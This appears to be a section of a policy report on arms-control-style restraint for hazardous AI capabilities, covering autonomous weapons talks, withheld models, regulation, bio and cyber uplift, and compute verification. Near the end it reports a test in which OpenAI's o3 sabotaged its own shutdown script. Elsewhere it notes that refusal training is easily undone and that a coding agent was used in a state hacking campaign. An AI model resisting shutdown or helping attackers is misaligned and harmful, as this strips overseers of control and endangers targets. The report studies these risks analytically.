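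Both countries also kept competing to develop AI. In the week of the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, and Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead. These controls should not count as American restraint, because they restrict a rival while the United States keeps the chips for itself.

Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen for a "peace declaration". The three leaders said nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. Putin said the declaration would not force any country to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

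### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Governments have discussed such weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that produced the ban on blinding lasers. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted governments to start negotiating a binding agreement in 2026.

The convention's review conference met in Geneva in November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, and more than 100 states wanted new law of some kind, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal. Russia objected and held its position through an all-night session.

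On 21 November, the delegates settled for a weaker mandate. They have until 2028 "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might not be legally binding. Stanciuc (2026), in *You cannot hold a machine accountable*, attributes the result to Russia alone, while CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes it to opposition from both Russia and the United States. Campaigners called the mandate watered down, while Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half empty.

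So far no state has had to give up an autonomous weapon at any stage. Armed drones that can strike on their own have already appeared in a few conflicts, campaigners told the Associated Press, though armies have not adopted them widely (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). This slow adoption does not show restraint, because armies may be waiting until the weapons are more reliable or cheaper, and the major military powers have been defending their freedom to build them.

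Autonomous weapons have more committed defenders than blinding lasers had in 1995. The United States was the only open opponent of a ban on those lasers, and it dropped its objection that year. The seven countries could pursue their treaty outside the convention, as Canada did with landmines, but the governments that most want autonomous weapons would be free not to join.

### Wider proposals and an argument against them

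Some governments and researchers want broader agreements. In July 2025 China published a global action plan for AI and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The plan covers international cooperation, technology sharing and frameworks for governing AI. In Brookings' narrower *Advancing human control of military AI*, an American and a Chinese author suggest what their countries could do about acceptable uses of AI in national security.

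*Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that agreements on AI in nuclear affairs may have better prospects than agreements on AI or nuclear weapons separately. The main reason to consider such agreements is that ordinary arms control is doing badly. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and that year's conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement.

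Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject arms control for AI. They argue that China wants international rules because it intends to break them while American courts hold the United States to its word, and because it is behind and slowing everyone else down would help it catch up. They also think arms control is the wrong tool, since negotiators can count missiles, but the same AI model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign.

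As evidence of Chinese intentions, they cite a cyber-espionage campaign that the American AI developer Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding tool to carry out 80 to 90 percent of the work, against about 30 targets, and broke into roughly four. None of the US–China understandings so far clearly covers this kind of hacking.

They would rather see the United States deny China chips, software and expertise, and develop AI as fast as it can. They acknowledge that this policy is also hard to enforce. Singapore has charged three men over servers with restricted chips, and Reuters found at least eleven Chinese organisations trying to rent such chips through cloud services. Their argument is strongest against a general limit on AI development. It is weaker against a promise about a single use, such as nuclear launch, because neither side has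 much reason to break such a promise. For the same reason, both sides would give up very little by making it.

### Models that developers withheld

Developers began withholding models well before these talks. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared that people would use it to produce deceptive text in bulk. It released smaller versions first and the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 was weak by today's standards, and the nine-month delay did not put any armed force at a disadvantage.

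Anthropic's Mythos Preview is a more serious case. In April 2026 the company disclosed that the model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access to selected defenders so that they could start fixing the flaws before attackers found them. An intelligence service would value such a model. Anthropic had already developed and tested it, and showed restraint only in limiting who could use it. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that this delayed the capability's spread but did not contain it.

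Dodge and Hochberg report that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a vaguely worded demand to treat its newest models as subject to export controls, and that the company withdrew its Mythos and Fable models from public release. The order supposedly followed a demonstration by Amazon researchers that users could get around the models' safeguards. This account should be read with some caution because, according to the article's footnotes, Anthropic's own model, Claude, wrote most of that section. The public has since regained access to the Fable line. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic introduced in November, is now among the strongest publicly available models.

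A developer's decision to release a model depends partly on its own capability thresholds. The developer describes a dangerous ability, tests each new model for it, and promises stronger safeguards once a model reaches that level. Anthropic has two such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for help with known types and a higher one for help with novel ones. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), its safety report on the model, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. It still released the model, because reaching the threshold calls for stronger safeguards, not for withholding the model.

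In November the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), agreed but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. The thresholds therefore do not stop a company from developing a model and rarely stop it from selling one. They do more to limit what customers can do with the model, since a safeguard that blocks help with a pathogen removes that use as long as it works.

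### Whether a company's decision counts

In the weapons cases, states made the decision to hold back, but there is a case for counting companies' decisions too. Dodge and Hochberg think a single firm can now generate offensive cyber capability beyond what states can achieve. If only one company has a capability and limits access to it, the immediate effect is much the same as if a government had held back, and the company loses sales.

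The case against counting companies' restraint is stronger, at least for anyone who wants to learn how states behave. A company cannot bind its rivals or its own government, and it can quickly reverse its decision. Its motives are also hard to establish. It might withhold a model to protect the public, to avoid lawsuits, or because it lacks the computing capacity to serve millions of users. The Chinese firm Norinco apparently stopped selling its blinding laser in the 1990s, but that alone would not have shown that China's army was willing to do without one.

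Withheld models are best treated as cases in which companies temporarily refrained from fielding a capability. They show that a developer will sometimes give something up to keep a dangerous capability from spreading, but they provide very little evidence about whether a government would give up the same capability. Even the Commerce Department's intervention does not settle that question, because an export control is meant to keep a technology from foreigners and need not stop American agencies from using it.

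### European powers and American bills

Binding rules can turn a company's choice into a state's decision. The European Union has gone furthest. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web explained that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*

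The Commission's clearest power is over fielding, since it can keep a model off the European market. The law exempts AI made exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so European armed forces have given up nothing under it.

American law so far mostly requires AI developers to disclose information. California has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026. New York will require much the same from January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois will add annual independent audits in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). A developer can meet all these requirements and still release any model it builds.

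Three federal proposals would go further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None had become law by early December.

| Proposal | Backing | Distinctive terms | Stage it could affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards | Fielding |
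| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Fielding |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for models' unintended actions against third parties; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Development and fielding |

The SAFE AI Act is unusual because it would let a regulator limit the growth of capabilities, which could stop companies from building a model. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, which is a long time in this field. If the regulator used this power, the American armed forces might have to wait for capabilities they wanted while Chinese developers carried on. Dodge and Hochberg oppose AI arms control largely because they expect that outcome, and supporters of the draft would have to persuade Congress that the risk was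 worth taking.

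## Which conditions for restraint could hold for hazardous AI capabilities

Restraint is more likely for some AI capabilities than for others. AI help with biological weapons is most like the weapons that states have given up, because most governments have little use for it and a treaty already bans biological weapons. AI that automates AI research is least like them. The table shows how well four capabilities meet the conditions that mattered in the weapons cases.

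| Condition | Help with biological weapons | Autonomous cyberattack | AI in weapons and nuclear command | AI that automates AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military utility and substitutes | Low for most states, which have trained biologists and other weapons | High; human hackers are slower and scarcer | High in weapons; low for the decision to launch | Very high; no good substitute |
| Cost | No obstacle | No obstacle | Little obstacle | Very high, but companies are paying |
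| Norm | Strong | Weak | Growing for nuclear launch, disputed for weapons | Almost none |
| Fear of retaliation | Little effect | Some, but attackers are hard to identify | Some | Little in kind; some risk of a preventive attack |
| Verification | Possible for public models only | Very hard | Very hard | Perhaps possible through chips and data centres |
| Actors who must cooperate | Few at the frontier, more as models spread | Very many | Nine states for nuclear launch, many for weapons | A few companies, mostly in two countries |

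### Help with biological weapons

A state that wants biological weapons can hire biologists, so it would gain little from a model that coaches beginners. Terrorists and others without training would gain more. Most governments therefore have an interest in stopping mass killing from becoming cheap, the same interest that Meselson urged on Washington in the 1960s.

It is unclear how much current models would help a beginner. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half had only the internet, and the others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off. Four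 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

This result is only partly reassuring. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants with AI also got further through most of the tasks. Pooling the results afterwards, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. On the other hand, the trial supplied a working laboratory and materials, which a terrorist would have to obtain, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

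AI made a much bigger difference to work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four sets of problems for which expert scores existed. The two results are compatible if the remaining obstacle is manual skill, which a chatbot teaches badly. But the laboratory trial used models that are now more than a year old, and Anthropic has since treated one of its own models as able to help with known types of biological weapon.

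The other conditions mostly favour restraint. Blocking help with biological weapons costs a developer little, since few paying customers need it, although an imprecise filter also hinders vaccine research. The norm against these weapons is strong, and the United States, China and Russia all belong to the Biological Weapons Convention. Fear of retaliation, however, has little effect on terrorists.

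Verification is harder because outsiders cannot test a model that a military laboratory keeps to itself, though anyone can test whether a public model refuses a dangerous request. Patell and Guest note that someone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse. Every developer that publishes a capable model's weights therefore has to cooperate, because one that does not could undo much of the others' work.

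Military utility could also rise. Ovchinnikov won over Soviet leaders with the promise of genetic engineering, and an ambitious adviser could now make a similar promise about AI. A government that believed the promise might support limits on public models while secretly using an unrestricted one. States are therefore much more likely to agree to keep the capability from terrorists than to reach an agreement that reliably binds their own laboratories.

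### Autonomous cyberattack

States already attack one another's computers routinely. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* summarises a lecture in which the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the centre had handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026. The centre believed that about three-quarters were linked to states. The figures do not show how many attackers used AI, but they show that governments find cyberattacks useful.

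AI is making cyberattacks cheaper. The NCSC has observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Attackers took software that security testers had developed and combined it with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using the most prominent of these tools, Artex. As recently as the start of November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had seen no rise in attacks to match the surge in newly discovered flaws.

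The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, and the NCSC said their tools gave them no new capability. Speed and low cost are still useful to attackers without new capability. The NCSC expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks without fundamentally changing what attackers want (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026).

The newest models can also break into better-defended networks. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, builds simulated networks for models to attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into its hardest network in every completed run, without human help or a planted weakness. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50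 of compute. But the simulation had no security team, and a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that public users face, which a government with its own model could do too. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warns that frontier models are changing the risk for every organisation.

AI can also find weaknesses that experts have missed. HAWK is a scheme for digital signatures, which prove that a message or website is authentic. It was designed to withstand future quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for an American standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the Mythos Preview model, working with a researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, found a much better attack in about 60 hours,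 at a cost of roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected work of breaking the scheme from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

Nobody had deployed HAWK, and its larger versions are still impractical to break. *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), published by Leiden University, where one of the designers is based, treats the discovery as evidence both of AI's promise and of how hard it is to secure computers against future attacks. Anthropic told the designers before it published. Almost any state could afford to spend $100,000 looking for such a weakness, and an intelligence agency that found this one could have kept quiet, waited for governments to adopt the scheme, and then forged signatures.

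Utility is therefore high, cost is no obstacle, and the norm against hacking is weak because so many governments do it. Fear of retaliation might restrain some attacks, since every rich country has networks worth attacking. But a victim has to know whom to punish, which is harder when criminals and governments use the same tools. Verification is hard too, because a state can prepare an attack without building anything that a satellite or an inspector could count. Current AI tools are easy to detect in use, but the NCSC warns that later ones may be stealthier. The number of actors is also growing as open models improve.

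A complete ban would also hurt defenders, who need the same ability to find flaws before attackers do. In Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026), the NCSC official Dave Chismon warns that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

Limits on targets look more promising than a ban. Nuclear powers share an interest in keeping AI-driven attacks out of one another's command networks, because an intrusion could look like the start of a war. But such a rule would resemble the old rules on submarines and bombers, which collapsed in wartime. It would probably help most in peacetime, when neither side wants a crisis.

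### Weapons, nuclear command and automated research

Most of the conditions favor keeping AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Leaders have little reason to give that decision to a machine, and only nine states have the weapons. Verification is the weak point. Lamberth and Scharre observe that an adversary probably could not see whether a state was keeping a limit on AI in nuclear command. As with rainmaking, this matters less while neither side wants what it has promised to give up.

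AI in conventional weapons is much more attractive. Many armed forces expect it to transform war, and in 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million. A permitted weapon and a banned one may differ only in their software, which an army could change after the inspectors left. Lamberth and Scharre suggest banning something visible instead, such as all small armed drones, whether or not they are autonomous. Inspectors could check such a ban more easily, but armies would have to give up far more than autonomy, and few are likely to agree to that after the war in Ukraine.

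AI that automates AI research would be even harder to forgo, because it could improve every other capability. Patell and Guest mention that a small lead in AI might compound into a much larger one. Models already help developers build their successors, and in cryptography they can do much of the research themselves. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview took a week to find a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption standard. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves that the attack was correct. Automation also makes promises harder to keep, because a model that refuses dangerous requests might still help build a successor that accepts them.

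Cost may slow AI companies, but it has not stopped them. In January 2025 President Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan by OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX to build AI infrastructure. Dodge and Hochberg note that spending has lagged well behind the announcement. Cost helped end radiological weapons and the American nuclear-powered cruise missile because a government had to pay for a weapon with no other use, whereas AI companies can sell each model while they work on the next.

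Only a few companies can train frontier models, and this is the one condition that clearly favours limiting automated research. Danger to the owner could become another. The United States gave up its nuclear-powered cruise missile partly because engineers could not rule out losing control of it in a test. A government that feared losing control of automated research would have a selfish reason to stop, whatever its rivals did. Stopping would still be harder than giving up the missile, which had a substitute, because no alternative to automated research works as fast.

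### Banning one ability of a general-purpose model

Lamberth and Scharre argue that AI is hard to control because it is a general-purpose technology, it is still emerging, and compliance is hard to verify. They compare AI to electricity, and say a rule of "No AI" would be as impractical as 19th-century states declaring "No industrialization".

A ban on one ability has the same problem, because a frontier model has no separate part for hacking or biology that inspectors could remove. Patell and Guest point out that dangerous abilities may appear as a by-product of general progress, so a developer would have to actively suppress them. Even then, a model with general scientific ability might help people invent the forbidden weapon another way. Developers can also train a model to refuse, but users keep finding ways around refusals. Restricting access works only while nobody steals the model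 or builds an equivalent.

Lamberth and Scharre also answer their first difficulty. Governments trying to control the weapons of the industrial age banned poison gas, not chemistry, and they could likewise ban particular uses of AI. The protocol on blinding lasers shows that a ban defined by purpose can outlast changes in the technology. However, such a ban restrains only those who intend to keep it. It may be enough for armies that see little value in the forbidden use, but it would not stop a criminal who has downloaded a capable model.

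The second difficulty is that states hesitate to give up an emerging technology when they do not know what it will be worth. For cyberattack, that uncertainty has shrunk since Lamberth and Scharre wrote in 2023, but so has the opportunity to act before attackers come to rely on the technology. Governments banned blinding lasers in the short period after armies had found the weapon disappointing and before they had adopted it, whereas AI has disappointed its military users much less.

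### Checking chips and data centres

Limits on training may be easier to verify than limits on use, because training needs equipment that people can count. Lamberth and Scharre describe leading models trained on thousands of specialised chips for weeks at a time. An agreement would cap the compute used to train any model. Governments would track chips from the factory, register the large data centres, and check that none had run a bigger training job than it had declared. The system could still work if some chips went untracked, since a cheat would need a great many to gain much.

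Patell and Guest break the problem into two claims that a rival would have to believe. The first is that the AI systems the rival knows about lack the forbidden abilities or would not use them. To check this, inspectors would need to examine models whose workings the developer wants to keep secret. The second is that there are no secret systems. Checking that means looking for hidden data centres, and a thorough search might expose military secrets, the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe. Engineers have proposed chips that would enforce limits themselves, but the technology may take several more years.

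Better methods also make any fixed limit on compute less effective over time. According to Lamberth and Scharre, the compute needed to reach a given score on a standard image-recognition test halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. If that rate applied to frontier models, a model that needs slightly more compute than the limit allows today would need about a sixteenth of that amount in three years. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would affect more companies and more harmless work.

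Limiting compute is also a poor way to control a model after training, because running a model takes far less compute than training it. Open models comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3 and DALL·E appeared within 14 and 15 months of the originals, and Meta's LLaMA leaked online. A developer can also use a stronger model's answers to train its own. Dodge and Hochberg think the Chinese company DeepSeek almost certainly did this with Western models. A limit on training therefore has to take effect before anyone builds a dangerous model.

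Checks on compute could slow the next generation of models, and with it the automation of AI research, but they would do little about cyberattacks that use open models already in circulation, and nothing about how a state uses a small AI system in its nuclear command. They also depend on a few countries controlling the equipment for making advanced chips. American export controls exploit this, but they give China and its suppliers a reason to develop alternatives.

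### Promising not to abuse an advantage

A leading state might build very powerful AI but promise not to use it to endanger other states' survival. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could make such a promise credible. They are concerned with a "decisive strategic advantage", which would let a country get its way in every area of power indefinitely. They accept that such an advantage may be impossible and that a rival might fear it anyway, and a frightened rival might attack first.

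In the model, country A may be restrained or aggressive, and country B cannot tell which. B can attack now or wait. Suppose that B would lose 10 points by attacking and 200 if A dominated it, and that an aggressive A would gain 100 by dominating B.

Spending a large sum now would not prove A's good faith, because an aggressive A would also spend it to prevent the attack, and would still gain 100 points by breaking its promise afterward. A penalty for breaking the promise is more useful, but it has to reduce A's payoff by at least 100 points. Losing its reputation is unlikely to hurt A that much, particularly if A becomes so strong that it no longer needs other countries' goodwill.

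Even if B trusts A's current leaders, aggressive ones may replace them before A gains its advantage. With these numbers, B should wait only if it puts the chance of that at 5 percent or less, since a 5 percent chance of losing 200 points is as bad as a certain loss of 10.

Patell and Guest suggest several measures that might be stronger together. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave, or give Congress more control over a first strike. More speculatively, it could keep many of its AI chips in a foreign country and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Patell and Guest acknowledge that the most drastic ideas are far outside normal policy, and that an aggressive state might take the chips back by force.

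The history of biological weapons gives some reason to doubt that rivals would believe a promise not to abuse a decisive advantage, because the KGB went on telling Soviet scientists that the American programme continued after Nixon had ended it. Patell and Guest's best answer is that partial reassurance may be enough. Suppose B sees an even chance that a decisive advantage is possible, an even chance that A will get it, and a 10 percent chance that A will then abuse it. The overall risk is 2.5 percent, so B waits. The United States would also benefit from avoiding a war, though critics may call such promises a concession to rivals.

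Even a fully credible promise would leave the capability in place. It could make a preventive war less likely, but it would not stop criminals from misusing a model or developers from losing control of one.

### Would limits bind only the United States?

Dodge and Hochberg argue that an AI agreement would bind only the United States. They cite the Soviet record on arms control and Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which the other powers knew about and failed to punish. They also criticise Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme to share civilian nuclear technology, because some of the technology and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes.

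The Soviet biological programme supports their view even more strongly. But the United States lost little when the Soviets cheated, because it had already decided it did not need the weapons. The same argument supports a promise to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions, or to stop public models from helping terrorists make biological weapons, since a state that kept either promise would lose little if others broke it.

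It does not support an unverified limit on training frontier models, where a country that cheated could gain a large lead. Dodge and Hochberg are right that the United States would take a serious risk by accepting such a limit. Each side would have to be able to detect the other's violations early enough to catch up, and to leave the agreement if the violations continued. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed withdrawal at six months' notice, but six months could be a long time in AI.

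Dodge and Hochberg's own policy is to deny China chips and expertise, but smuggling and rented cloud computing would undermine this as well as verification. Denial does not need China's consent, but it gives American inspectors no access to Chinese data centres. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's control over key parts of the chip industry has a half-life of five to ten years. If so, the United States might get better terms by negotiating while it still has that control.

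They also want the United States to go as fast as possible, although some of the evidence they cite counts against doing so. In a 2025 test by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script for shutting it down in 79 of 100 runs. When researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100. The setting was artificial, but if developers cannot reliably control their models, winning the race would not make a country safe.

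### How far the comparison with weapons holds

Maas is more hopeful about restraint, within limits, and argues in the Verfassungsblog essay that states have held back more often than their rational interests would suggest and more often than people expected at the time. One example comes from AI itself. In the early 1990s DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more applied computing.

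In that example, DARPA was cutting a programme with no large market behind it, whereas AI now has one. Maas lists three features that seem to have helped states hold back on their own: the technology took a long time to develop, with an uncertain payoff and nothing profitable to sell along the way; a single institution controlled it; and the public disliked it. All three are weaker or absent in AI. A serious accident could change public opinion quickly, but it would not remove the revenue or give one agency control of the technology.

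Dodge and Hochberg call it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons. They have a point about frontier training. Its nearest historical parallel is industrialisation, which no great power gave up, and a government that wanted to stop it would have to overrule companies and their customers as well as its generals. The comparison with weapons holds up better for particular uses of AI. Whether to let a machine launch nuclear weapons is a decision about military utility, much like officials' decisions about rainmaking or biological weapons, and governments can make it without settling what to do about AI in general.

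Maas thinks states can act without waiting for a treaty. Lawyers and officials could also influence how policymakers see AI, change the interests of the institutions that build it, or steer hardware investment towards less dangerous kinds of system. Several weapons programmes ended because of decisions like these inside one government. Redirecting AI investment would be much harder than cancelling a missile, however, because companies are planning data centres on the scale of Stargate.
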